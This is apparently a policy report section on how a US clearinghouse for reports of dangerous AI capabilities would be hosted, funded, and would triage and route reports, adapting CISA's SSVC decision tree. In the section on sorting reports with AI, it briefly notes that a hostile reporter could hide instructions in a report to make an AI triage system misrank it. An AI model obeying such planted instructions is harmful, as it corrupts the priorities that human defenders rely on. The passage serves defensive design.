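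Lightwell, a private clearinghouse that IBM and Red Hat launched in June, has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. It has 20,000 engineers behind it and sells its premium service to large customers, so its total is hardly a fair benchmark for a small public office. But it shows that a clearinghouse can publish a count of its fixes without giving attackers anything useful.

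Gold Eagle handles software vulnerabilities, so even if it succeeds, it would not be the clearinghouse that Kraprayoon and colleagues had in mind. A separate section of the order covers access to unreleased models, and K&L Gates says Gold Eagle doesn't change that process.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers the company's most capable models, shows how a capability clearinghouse would differ from Gold Eagle. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had counted 37,966 vulnerabilities found with the project's help. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 5,276 real, distinct flaws in the portion Anthropic lists publicly, of which 217 had fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Gold Eagle treats each flaw as a separate case with its own program, vendor and patch, while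 a capability clearinghouse would treat all of them as evidence for a single report that a model can find thousands of flaws in widely used software.

The staff who received that report would want to know which other developers were close to the same ability and when a criminal group might get it. The order doesn't assign anyone at Gold Eagle to find out. A developer whose model was good at designing pathogens would have no reason to contact Gold Eagle.

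### One intake, many responders

A single intake office reduces duplicated work. If ten developers each dealt directly with eight agencies, they would need 80 working relationships, compared with 18 if everyone went through one office. A researcher who found that a model can design toxins would also not have to work out whether to report it to the health department, Homeland Security or the FBI.

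A central office can also see patterns that individual defenders would miss. If three companies each reported a modest gain in the same skill, no single report would be alarming. Together, the reports would suggest that the skill is spreading and that securing one company's model will not contain it.

Responding is different because the knowledge it requires is spread across the government. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, knows which details of weapon design matter, and it would make little sense for a 15-person office to learn them from scratch. Kraprayoon and colleagues borrow the idea of dividing responsibility among agencies from critical infrastructure protection, where a different federal agency looks after each sector.

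The obvious objection to a single clearinghouse is that if every report passes through one office, its failures affect everyone. In November 2026 an intruder got into part of the systems of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions. FinCEN took systems offline and extended reporting deadlines, but did not say what information the attackers might have seen, according to *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The intrusion delayed reports and may have exposed old ones. The CIA and the FBI had also suffered recent breaches, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. Delaying a capability report by a few weeks would do more harm if a rival developer were only months from the same result.

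Moussouris has a similar worry about VINCE, that an adversary who wants unpatched flaws could try to steal them all from one database instead of breaking into more than a thousand software projects one by one. Capability reports would be less immediately useful to a thief, who would learn what a model can do without getting the model. But the thief would learn which company's weights were most worth stealing, and the reports that O'Brien and colleagues want would describe that company's safeguards and response plans.

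Funding cuts and political interference can also stop a single office from doing its job. In 2025 the CVE database, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, nearly lost its government funding, and many experts criticised it as a single point of failure, according to IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up*. A clearinghouse whose director answers to the President could hold back a report that embarrassed a favoured company or speed up one about a company in disfavour. Ordinary turnover also does damage, because an office that depends on personal contacts has to rebuild some of them after each change of leadership. In November 2026, for example, the White House was reorganising its cyber policy and operations after a leadership shake-up, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

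O'Brien and colleagues partly answer the objection by treating the central office as a minimum, with companies and agencies expected to keep their own channels. A developer with an urgent cyber finding could then tell CISA and the clearinghouse at the same time. Congress could add a deadline for forwarding serious reports and require a copy to go to an inspector general, which would make it harder for anyone to suppress one. The clearinghouse could also keep only summaries and leave the full test results with the developer until a defender needed them. With those changes, one intake office still seems better than eight, mainly because the eight would be unlikely to share their reports with each other.

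### What $8 million would buy

Kraprayoon and colleagues estimate that the office would initially cost $8 million a year. Fifteen full-time staff at $400,000 each would take $6 million. Reporting and information-sharing systems would cost $1.5 million, outreach and meetings of the lead agencies $300,000, and training $200,000. They adapted these figures from the 2025 budget request for CISA's vulnerability management work, so the estimate has some basis in an existing office that processes technical reports.

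They expect between 100 and 1,000 capability reports a year, at first mostly from the 5 to 10 companies that develop the most advanced models. They don't explain how they reached this range, and the workload depends heavily on where in the range the actual number falls. The table assumes that 10 of the 15 staff each spend 1,800 hours a year on triage.

| Reports a year | Reports per company, if 10 companies or 5 send them all | Budget per report | Triage time per report |
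|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 to 20 | $80,000 | 180 hours |
| 300 | 30 to 60 | About $27,000 | 60 hours |
| 1,000 | 100 to 200 | $8,000 | 18 hours |

With 100 reports, an analyst could spend more than a month on each, which is enough time to interview the testers and consult outside experts. With 1,000, the analyst would have a little over two days for each.

Whether the range is realistic depends largely on what counts as one report. Suppose each company produces four important models or updates a year, tests each once during training and once before release, and files a separate report for each of four kinds of threat. That makes 32 reports per company, or 160 to 320 across five to ten companies. If each company instead covers all four threats in one report per test, the total falls to 40 to 80, below the range. If each company updates its models every month and files separately for each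 threat, the total rises to 480 to 960. The clearinghouse could therefore change its workload severalfold by redesigning the form.

Several assumptions behind the estimate have become harder to defend since 2024. For example, the budget was for an alarm system, but continuous monitoring of cyber capabilities would bring in many more routine reports.

Security would probably cost more too. The $1.5 million for technology covers the initial systems for reporting and sharing information. Hersman argues that handling weapons-related findings properly takes secure facilities, classified computers and staff with high-level clearances. An office that had to provide all of these itself would probably use up its technology budget very quickly, although a host that already has them could share some.

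Hiring may be the hardest part. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. Kraprayoon and colleagues want the office to use special federal authority to hire people directly and pay them more flexibly. Hersman suggests temporary assignments from companies and a reserve of vetted experts, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has also proposed. Borrowed experts would know the technology well, but a developer may hesitate to file a report that a competitor's employee will read.

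Automation could bring the cost down. Gold Eagle is meant to use AI to remove duplicate reports, and a clearinghouse could use similar tools to compare a new report with old ones or spot a missing test. A person who knows the field would still need to judge how much a biological finding matters.

### Five possible hosts

Kraprayoon and colleagues compared BIS with CAISI, CISA and the Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies. If the government cannot create an office, they suggest using an independent organisation such as MITRE, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC. The table combines their assessment with later developments.

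| Host | Expertise | Trust | Security and sharing | Legal powers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | AI and chips, from export controls | Companies may fear enforcement | Used to company secrets, but limited in sharing them | Export licences and industry surveys | Too few resources for this role in 2024 |
| CAISI | Testing models | Not a regulator, but increasingly close to the White House | Mostly suited to unclassified tests, in Hersman's view | None over developers | $10 million a year |
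| CISA | Cyber threats | Long-standing partnerships, many now frozen | Experienced in sharing across government | Protection for cyber reports while the 2015 law lasts | Badly weakened, according to Stamos |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons and AI testing | Partnerships with industry and universities | Classified test facilities | Controls on nuclear secrets | A very small office in 2024 |
| MITRE or the Software Engineering Institute | Technical research; coordinating disclosure at the latter | Independent, with no product to sell | Set up to hold sensitive data | None | CERT/CC short of analysts |

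CISA was arguably the strongest candidate in 2024. It ran a system for sharing information about cyber threats with most of the agencies that would need capability reports. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, also has responsibilities for chemical, biological and nuclear threats and for disasters. The department can exempt its advisory committees from open-meeting rules, so companies could discuss a dangerous model in private. But Stamos says the Trump administration has since severely weakened CISA, ended an important mechanism for working with industry and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. Stamos criticizes the administration's approach, but if he is even roughly right, CISA would have to rebuild before taking on a new field.

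The Energy Department has the best facilities for handling secrets, and its nuclear security staff would themselves help defend against reported threats. It is the natural first recipient for findings about nuclear weapons. But it would struggle to take in reports of every kind, because its office was much smaller than the other candidates and most reports would have nothing to do with the department's main work.

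An independent host would be further from politics. K&L Gates says a federally funded research centre such as the Software Engineering Institute must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private industry. Companies can therefore show it things they would not show a rival or a regulator. However, the institute must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Defense Department, which has been in a legal fight with Anthropic. It is also unclear whether a company that sends a report to a university-run platform has shared it "with the federal government", which the 2015 cyber law requires for the report to be protected. Kraprayoon and colleagues add that an independent coordinator might need its own protection from antitrust law if it passed information between developers.

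The Frontier Security Institute, an independently governed affiliate of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, already describes itself as a clearinghouse between AI laboratories and the federal government. It offers to combine findings that laboratories cannot legally share with each other and to explain them to officials. This could be useful, but no private organisation can require a developer to report or an agency to respond.

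### The case for BIS, two years on

Kraprayoon and colleagues picked BIS because it was already receiving reports under the Biden order, understood AI chips from its work on export controls, and knew the cloud and hardware companies that can see who is training large models. If a report shows that a model gives real help with weapons, BIS can also use export controls to keep the model, or the chips needed to copy it, from foreign adversaries.

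BIS's experience collecting reports counts for less now, because it had only about a year of it before President Trump revoked the order. Staff who worked on the 2024 survey may remember which questions produced useful answers, but BIS no longer receives reports regularly.

The greater difficulty is that BIS can punish the companies that report to it. Under export rules, letting a foreign employee see controlled technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. A developer that reports a dangerous biological result may have to name the people who ran the test, and some may be foreign citizens. Hersman warns that sharing controlled findings can expose a laboratory to civil penalties and criminal liability, which makes it safer to stay silent. A developer's lawyer would also remember the export controls on Anthropic's models when deciding how much to tell BIS.

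Fear of enforcement would most affect voluntary reports about findings too early or too odd to fit the legal definition, and these are often the most valuable reports. It would not deter every company, because a legal duty to report would leave less room for choice, and BIS could learn about a capability from the news and impose controls anyway.

BIS also has trouble passing information on, partly because the Defense Production Act, which it used to collect its reports, restricts disclosure of what companies submit in confidence. That reassures companies, but a clearinghouse also has to be able to warn others quickly, such as an electricity utility. Congress could fix this in the law that created the clearinghouse, and it could forbid BIS's enforcement staff to use the reports. Companies might not trust such a ban inside one small bureau, however, since the same senior officials would oversee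 both the clearinghouse and the enforcement staff.

Putting the intake in CAISI and making BIS one of the defenders would be simpler. BIS would then receive the reports where export controls might help, and the developer would know in advance which reports BIS would see. CAISI's staff already test models and can tell a careful evaluation from a poor one. But the clearinghouse's $8 million would nearly double CAISI's budget, and CAISI would need protection from White House pressure at least as much as BIS would. CAISI's advantage is modest, and a well-funded office in BIS would probably work better than a neglected one in CAISI.

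### A fusion centre for classified threats

In intelligence work, a fusion centre combines information from several organisations so that analysts can see what no single organisation knows. In Hersman's proposed AI Threat Fusion Center, companies would tell the government what they see in their models and among their users, and the government would tell companies what it knows about the people trying to misuse those models.

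A hypothetical case shows why she wants information to flow in both directions. An intelligence agency learns that a hostile group has most of what it needs for a biological weapon but keeps failing at one stage. A developer has tested its model on several other stages but not that one, because nobody without access to classified information knows that it matters. Under the 2024 design, the developer would report reassuring results and the clearinghouse would have little reason to question them. At a fusion centre, cleared experts could ask for the missing test or run it themselves.

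The centre would share sensitive information every day, assess risks using intelligence, run classified evaluations and advise on whether dangerous findings are safe to publish. Companies would send it findings about capabilities, high-risk prompts and outputs, signs of foreign targeting and patterns of suspicious behaviour, but no identifiable user logs or proprietary information. Hersman wants firewalls to keep regulators and police from using this material to punish them. She points to the National Counterterrorism Center as a model because it combines information from several intelligence agencies under written rules that protect Americans' data. Companies and the government would jointly govern the centre.

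She would begin with biology because biological attacks are rare and the evidence that would help a developer judge the danger is often classified. Cyberattacks, by contrast, are common, so defenders know roughly what to expect and already have ways to exchange warnings. She cites a 2025 benchmark study in which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but acknowledges that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

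The plan handles secrets better than the 2024 proposal does, but it has drawbacks. Only US citizens could get clearances, and the process would be slow, which would exclude many of the researchers who understand the models best. The centre would both run its own evaluations and interpret other people's, so it might be slow to doubt its own results. Giving companies a share in its governance could build trust, but it could also let them influence how seriously the centre takes findings about their products. Local hospitals and utilities can't read classified reports, so the centre would have to produce unclassified versions, and someone would have to decide quickly what those could include.

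Hersman wants the fusion centre to fill the gap in classified sharing and leave existing bodies to do what they already do, so it would fit quite well alongside a clearinghouse. The clearinghouse could receive all reports and pass those that need intelligence to the fusion centre, which would act as a specialised defender. Hersman leaves the choice of the centre's home agency to be made when it is set up.

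Other think tanks have come to similar views. Hersman notes that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published the 2024 proposal, now calls for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share intelligence with frontier developers, and the Center for a New American Security recommends sharing more information with the industry. People who study the problem no longer seem to think that reports from companies to the government are enough, though these recommendations don't show that a fusion centre would work.

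### The British and European offices

The UK AI Security Institute mainly evaluates AI models and has no power to block a release. Because it runs its own tests, it depends less than a clearinghouse would on what a company chooses to write down. It is also part of the government, so its staff can take an alarming result to British security officials without going through a regulator. Its weakness is that it tests models by agreement with their developers, who can refuse.

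The law requires developers to deal with the EU AI Office, but the office also enforces that law, so developers have the same reason to be guarded with it as with BIS. It has no duty to warn defenders.

An American clearinghouse should be able to receive reports from both American and British testers, since the British may be the first to notice a dangerous capability in an American model. Hersman thinks a joint international body would take too long to negotiate. She would build first on the existing link between CAISI and the British institute, and perhaps later on that of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Even these close allies would first have to settle how export controls apply to the findings they exchange.

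## How a clearinghouse ranks reports

Whichever agency hosts the clearinghouse, its staff will have to decide which reports need attention first. This triage combines four judgements, each of which needs different knowledge.

### The four steps of triage

| Step | Question | Who could do it | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking completeness | Does the report contain what the next person needs? | Clearinghouse staff, or software | A good form, but no access to the model |
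| Verifying the claim | Can the model really do this? | CAISI, or the lead agency's laboratories | The same model and tools, and experts in the field |
| Judging severity | How much harm could follow? | The lead agency, with help from intelligence analysts | Knowledge of attackers and their targets |
| Assigning a recipient | Who could reduce the harm? | Clearinghouse staff | Knowledge of what each agency does |

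A report can pass one of these steps and fail another. A complete report can still be wrong if the answers to the developer's test were in the model's training data. A report might also be true but unimportant because free software already does what the model does.

Verification is usually the step that takes the most work. To confirm a cyber result, CAISI or CISA could rerun the test on a copy of a real network, but they would need the same version of the model and the same tools, probably with the safeguards turned off. Biological results take longer to verify. In O'Brien and colleagues' example of a tool that designs pathogens, the lead agency checks the finding by experiment in a Defense Department laboratory. Someone other than the developer should repeat the tests that produce the most alarming results.

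Judging severity is a separate task, and it may require knowledge that the testers lack. For example, testers who have watched a model break into a simulated water plant may not know whether a real operator would notice and switch to manual control. People who run water plants would know, and what they say could determine whether the finding is treated as a minor problem or an emergency.

The agency that can verify a claim is often the one that should receive it, as CISA is in O'Brien and colleagues' cyber example, so the clearinghouse often has to send a claim on before it has been verified. Its staff must first judge how serious the claim would be if it were true. They should mark that judgement as provisional, or officials who see it later may mistake an urgent but unverified claim for an established fact.

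### CISA's decision tree for software flaws

Software security teams also have to rank reports, and they receive far more of them. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* says that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute worked with CISA to create SSVC in 2019, and that CISA developed its own version in 2020. SSVC uses a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until the last answer leads to an action. CISA's tree closely resembles the standard SSVC tree for coordinators, who, like a clearinghouse, handle problems that other people have to fix.

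In its guide to the tree, CISA (2022) sets out five decision points:

| Decision point | What the analyst decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whether attackers are using the flaw, or a method is public | None, public proof of concept, active |
| Automatable | Whether an attacker could reliably automate the attack | No, yes |
| Technical impact | How much control the attacker gains over the software | Partial, total |
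| Mission prevalence | How much essential work depends on the software | Minimal, support, essential |
| Public well-being impact | How badly an attack could hurt people | Minimal, material, irreversible |

Analysts combine the last two into one rating. It is high if the software directly provides an essential function or if the harm would be irreversible, low if both answers are "minimal", and medium otherwise. The tree then leads to one of four outcomes:

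- **Track:** no action for now, and a fix on the normal update schedule.
- **Track\*:** the same schedule, with closer monitoring.
- **Attend:** supervisors get involved, and the fix comes sooner than normal.
- **Act:** supervisors and leaders get involved, and the fix comes as soon as possible.

For example, a 2017 flaw in Apache Struts, software for building websites, let an attacker run commands on a server by sending it a specially written web request. Attackers were using the flaw by March 2017, so exploitation is active. Under CISA's guide, a flaw is probably automatable if it lets an attacker run code without logging in, so the second answer is yes. An attacker who can run any command has total control. The last rating depends on who uses the software. For an agency that pays benefits through a website built with Struts, the rating is high and the outcome is Act. For a town that uses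 Struts only for an events calendar, the rating might be low and the outcome Attend. The benefits agency's outcome would also have been Attend before the attacks began.

The tree has 36 possible combinations of answers. Eighteen lead to Track, four to Track\*, ten to Attend and four to Act, and all four that lead to Act require active exploitation. That requirement makes sense when there are too many flaws to fix at once. But for capability reports it would defeat the purpose of early warning, because someone would already be doing the harm. An AI version would have to consider how soon hostile groups could use the capability.

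CISA also doesn't let analysts answer "unknown". They have to choose the most reasonable value based on past events, and CISA acknowledges in its guide that this requires reliable historical evidence. Very little such evidence exists about AI capabilities, so an AI version should let analysts answer "unknown".

### Why O'Brien and colleagues prefer a tree to a score

The best-known alternative is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, analysts answer eight questions about a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs physical access to the machine, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and anything above that as critical.

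Both 2024 proposals suggest an AI equivalent of SSVC. O'Brien and colleagues argue that SSVC helps people decide what to do, while CVSS is subjective and focuses too narrowly on technical severity. Two software vulnerabilities discussed in CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* illustrate this narrowness. One could let an attacker make some insulin pumps deliver a dose under certain settings, and its CVSS score was 5.3, or medium. The other could give any logged-in user of a finance program full access to its database, and it scored 8.8. The first version of SSVC treated the pump as more urgent, calling for a fix ahead of the normal schedule, while the finance program could wait for its next scheduled update.

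*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) adds that CVSS scores look more exact than they are. The system's designers accept an error of half a point either way, so by the paper's calculation a flaw that scores 8.9 has about a 40% chance of actually being critical. The paper, which describes SSVC's second version, also recommends separate trees for different organisations, because a company that writes a patch makes a different decision from a hospital that installs it. Similarly, for an AI capability, a clearinghouse would have to decide whom to alert, while a DNA synthesis company would have to decide whether to change how it screens orders.

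NIST, the federal standards agency, found that the CVSS formula closely but not perfectly matches the expert opinion of the people who maintain it, so the formula is less arbitrary than its critics sometimes suggest. Those maintainers say that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it to measure risk. CERT/CC says many organisations do so anyway, and finds the answers to the individual questions more useful than the final score.

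### Do analysts agree with each other?

There is good evidence for the complaint that CVSS is subjective. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they disagreed on several of its questions even for common types of flaw. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of this group gave different severity ratings than before. Each person rated several flaws, so the share of ratings that changed was presumably smaller. Users seem to know about the problem, since 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

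It is less clear that SSVC is any better. CERT/CC reports a pilot in which six analysts rated nine flaws using identical fact sheets. It measured the analysts' agreement using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

| What the analysts judged | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 0.68 |
| Impact on the organisation's mission | 0.15 |
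| Impact on safety | 0.12 |
| Final priority, for the software's maker | 0.23 |
| Final priority, for an organisation using it | 0.30 |

The analysts agreed well about whether attackers were using a flaw, but hardly at all about how badly it could hurt people. The safety and mission questions had five possible answers each, which tends to lower kappa, and no two analysts were more than two steps apart on safety. But other conditions favoured agreement, since five of the six analysts had written SSVC and all six met to discuss their disagreements before CERT/CC calculated the figures. CERT/CC then made about ten changes to SSVC but didn't repeat the test.

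This is too little evidence to say that SSVC is more consistent than CVSS. O'Brien and colleagues make a stronger case that SSVC is useful, because it includes harm to people and ends in an action. The pilot also suggests that analysts using an AI version would have the most trouble agreeing on how many people a model could kill. They would probably agree on whether it passed a test.

A clearinghouse's choice of ranking system also makes a large difference to which reports come first. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied CVSS, SSVC and two other systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. CVSS and SSVC put flaws in the same quarter of their scales no more often than chance would predict. Some disagreement is to be expected because the two systems measure different things.

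Practice with shared examples may improve agreement. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, eight people rated threats using a severity score adapted to AI. After completing two practice examples, they answered the score's component questions but did not choose the severity level themselves. Any two people's answers produced the same level about 92% of the time. This figure is not corrected for chance, which could account for much of the agreement if most of the threats were similarly severe. The study also had no comparison group without the practice examples. Still, practice examples take little effort, and a clearinghouse could give the same set to developers, its own analysts and the lead agencies.

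### An illustrative tree for AI capabilities

The tree in this section is the author's illustration, and no agency uses it. Four of its five decision points have only two answers, because CERT/CC warns that it is easy to overcomplicate a tree and five decision points with three answers each would produce 243 combinations.

| Decision point | Values |
|---|---|
| Novelty | **Known:** the clearinghouse already has this finding about this model. **New:** anything else, including an old capability in a model that more people can get |
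| Evidence quality | **Claim only:** nothing that anyone could check. **Partial:** indirect tests, or tests that nobody else has repeated. **Confirmed:** someone independent of the finder has repeated the result |
| Severity | **High:** a successful attack could kill at least 100 people or do $1 billion of damage. **Lower:** anything less |
| Ease of access | **Near:** hostile groups have the capability or could get it within a year. **Distant:** they probably couldn't |
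| Available defences | **In place:** existing defences would stop most attacks. **Missing:** they wouldn't |

If a finding is already known, an analyst merges the report with the earlier one. For a new finding, the other four answers determine the outcome:

| Evidence | High severity, near access and missing defences | High severity, but distant access or defences in place | Lower severity |
|---|---|---|---|
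| Confirmed | Act | Attend | Track\* |
| Partial | Attend | Track\* | Track |
| Claim only | Track\* | Track | Track |

The outcomes keep CISA's names but need new meanings because a capability may have no patch. Under Track, the clearinghouse files the report and includes it in a regular summary for defenders. Under Track\*, an analyst also looks for missing evidence and sets a date to revisit the decision. Under Attend, a supervisor sends the report to the lead agency, which tests the claim and starts preparing. Under Act, the heads of the clearinghouse and the lead agency immediately agree on a response.

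Existing defences affect how a clearinghouse ranks a report of a dangerous AI capability. If a model can design toxins, the finding is much less urgent when synthesis companies' screening already stops orders for them than when the orders get through. CISA's analysts record whether a fix for a software flaw is available, but they don't use this to set the flaw's priority.

Four invented reports show how the tree works:

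1. A developer finds that its unreleased model can take over the controls of water plants. CAISI repeats the test and gets the same result. The developer plans to release the model in two months, and most plants have the weaknesses that it exploits.
2. An anonymous stranger writes that a public chatbot explained how to make a virus more contagious. The message doesn't include the chatbot's answer or say which version of the model produced it.
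3. A university team reports that a freely downloadable biological design tool can produce variants of a toxin that DNA screening misses. The team has tested the designs on computers but hasn't made any of them.
4. A researcher reports that a released model can find a common type of website flaw. The model's developer reported the same result last year.

| Report | Novelty | Evidence | Severity | Access | Defences | Outcome |
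|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water plants | New | Confirmed | High | Near | Missing | Act |
| Stranger's claim | New | Claim only | High | Near | Missing | Track\* |
| Biological design tool | New | Partial | High | Near | Missing | Attend |
| Website flaws | Known | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Merge |

The stranger's report would be as serious as any of the others if it were true, and it ranks low only because it lacks evidence. An analyst should therefore write back within a day or two. The first reply should ask which model the stranger used and offer a secure way to send the rest, because instructions for making a virus more contagious shouldn't be sent by ordinary email. If the stranger then sends the prompts and CAISI gets the same answer from the chatbot, the report moves straight from Track\* to Act.

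The duplicate still has some value. If nobody had confirmed the developer's result last year, an independent repeat would strengthen the evidence for the original report. If the researcher had found the same ability in a different company's model, the report would count as new, because hostile groups might be able to get the capability sooner.

A change in one answer can also move a report down. If the developer in the water-plant case cancelled the release, kept the model secure and had no rival within a year of matching it, access would become distant and the report would drop from Act to Attend. It would also drop to Attend if the plants fixed their weaknesses. Severity has a larger effect. If an analyst thought that a successful attack would kill no more than 80 people and do $500 million of damage, the report would drop two levels, to Track\*. That is worrying, given how little SSVC's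 own analysts agreed about harm to people. Two analysts should probably judge severity separately, and a supervisor should review any report on which they disagree.

The answers also go out of date. CISA tells its analysts to date their answers about exploitation, and a clearinghouse should do the same for access and defences. It would need to run a report through the tree again whenever the developer released the model, someone stole the weights or a rival's model gained the same capability.

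### Priority for trusted reporters

Answering five questions about every report takes time. As a shortcut, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving AI companies, outside testers and known experts an electronic signature, so that the system can automatically flag their reports as high priority. They expect the public to send more reports of lower credibility, though some of these may still be important.

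Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clearinghouse receives 200 reports a year from trusted reporters, 40 of them serious, and 800 from strangers, eight of them serious. A trusted report is then 20 times as likely to be serious, so it makes sense to read those first. But if the staff have time to study only 300 reports, they can read just 100 of the strangers' reports. If they choose those at random, they can expect to find about one of the eight serious ones.

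The staff would do better to sort the strangers' reports by evidence. Spending five minutes on each of the 800 would take about 67 hours. If they picked out 100 reports with something an analyst could test, and these included six of the eight serious ones, they would find six serious reports instead of one.

Outsiders' reports also contain information that trusted sources may leave out. The person who contradicts a developer's reassuring account may be a former employee or a researcher with no reputation yet. A clearinghouse that automatically put the developer's account first would be least likely to notice a problem when the developer was hiding one. In O'Brien and colleagues' biological example, academic researchers find a capability by giving a model tools and further training, and they go directly to the clearinghouse if the company doesn't report it.

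The signature would be safer if it affected only how soon someone reads a report, and not its severity rating. Reporters could also earn it, so that a stranger whose first report proved correct would have the next one read sooner. Trust should be specific to a field, since a company with excellent cyber testers may know little about viruses. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how to deal with "sockpuppets", several accounts that one person runs under different names. Sorting by evidence would help here too, because ten accounts repeating the same unsupported claim add nothing an analyst can test.

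### Sorting reports with AI

AI could do much of the first reading. The nearest evidence on how well this would work comes from reports of software flaws. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) describes an AI agent that assesses flaws using the text, screenshots and code in reports. Two people checked how faithfully the agent had interpreted 50 screenshots and 50 pieces of code, and gave it full marks on 48 of the screenshots and all of the code. In one of the two exceptions, an attack had opened the victim's calculator program, and the agent mistook the calculator for a tool that edits raw data.

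The agent did well at reading evidence, but these results don't show whether it ranks flaws correctly. Ranking accuracy is harder to measure because there may be no reliable right answer. The paper uses the CVSS scores in the US government's National Vulnerability Database as its standard, but acknowledges that such scores depend heavily on the analyst's expertise and information. An AI that matched them perfectly would also reproduce the analysts' inconsistencies.

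Prediction has a weaker record. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System uses machine learning to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Koscinski and colleagues studied flaws that CISA listed as exploited and found that fewer than 20% had ever received an estimate above 50% before CISA listed them. A team that looked only at flaws above 50% would have missed most of them. A low estimate may still be correct, and a flaw with a 10% chance of attack may still deserve a place near the top of the list.

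A capability clearinghouse would have few past cases on which to test an AI system for sorting reports. A hostile reporter could hide instructions in a report to make the AI rank it higher or lower. The clearinghouse might also have to rent its AI from one of the companies whose models the reports are about.

AI could still help by spotting duplicates and missing tests, and by drafting an answer to each question in the tree for an analyst to correct. It could safely move a report up the list, since a person would then read it. Moving reports down is riskier, so analysts should regularly read a random sample of the reports the AI ranked low. The share of serious reports in that sample would show how well the system works on the clearinghouse's own cases.

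### When a report goes to senior officials

An escalation threshold is the agreed level of severity or evidence at which a report goes to more senior officials. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and the government to use the same thresholds, so that company staff know when to report a finding and officials know when to involve the National Security Council.

Categories such as "high" leave a lot of room for disagreement. One official might use the word for a capability that would cause about ten expected deaths, and another for one that would cause 1,000 or more. One proposal is to keep the categories but have everyone agree on the rough order of magnitude each represents.

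Existing thresholds for harm vary about as much. In CISA's tree, harm counts as irreversible, the top category, if "multiple fatalities are likely". California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and O'Brien and colleagues would involve the President when a threat could kill hundreds. Almost any real help with a biological weapon would fall into CISA's top category, so a clearinghouse that adopted it unchanged couldn't use it to rank biological findings against each other.

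Some of the disagreement may arise because people count different things. Suppose a capability has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths, so one official could call it a ten-death capability and another a 1,000-death capability without disagreeing about any fact. A threshold should therefore specify whether it counts expected deaths or deaths in a successful attack. It should also specify the period it covers and whether it includes deaths that attackers could have caused without the model.

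The decision to escalate a report should depend on both its severity and how likely it is to be true. In the illustrative tree, only a confirmed finding can reach Act, which is probably too strict for the worst claims. If a report of a threat to 10,000 lives has a 10% chance of being true, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, ten times that of a certain threat to 100 lives. The clearinghouse could add a rule that any partly supported claim of more than 1,000 deaths goes to senior officials immediately, clearly marked as unconfirmed. Those officials could order faster testing and leave more disruptive measures until the results arrived.

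Someone also has to set the thresholds. O'Brien and colleagues propose that NIST develop the standard with developers, security researchers and outside testers. They also suggest the Frontier Model Forum as a possible leader, and recommend drawing on the thresholds for severe AI risks that 27 countries and the European Union promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to develop. Developers know best what their tests can measure, so they should have a large role in defining the evidence. But the number of deaths that justifies waking the President is a public decision, and an industry body is poorly suited to make it because a low threshold would burden its members.

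## Who receives the reports and how they are kept confidential

Once the clearinghouse identifies a serious report, its staff have to alert the people who can act on it while keeping attackers from learning what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues propose sending each report to a standing working group.

### The working groups

There would be one group for each kind of risk, and the President or Congress would name an agency to lead it. Besides checking reported threats and planning the response, the groups would help to set reporting standards. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest these leads:

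| Kind of risk | Lead | Some other members |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security | Energy Department, BIS |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Defense Threat Reduction Agency, State Department |
| Cyberattacks | CISA | Energy and Treasury cybersecurity offices |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration | State Department, BIS |
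| Deception, persuasion and political strategy | CISA | Federal Election Commission, FBI, Federal Trade Commission |
| Model autonomy | A team inside the clearinghouse | Two Treasury offices |

CAISI would join every group to provide AI expertise, and the White House science office would join to provide some oversight. The Justice Department, CISA's infrastructure staff and the National Science Foundation would also be members.

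Standing groups save time because the clearinghouse can send a report to all members at once and each agency already knows whom to work with. But they also spread a report widely on its first day. The biology list has 11 offices besides the lead, and the five bodies that belong to every group bring the total to 16, not counting any companies or universities that join.

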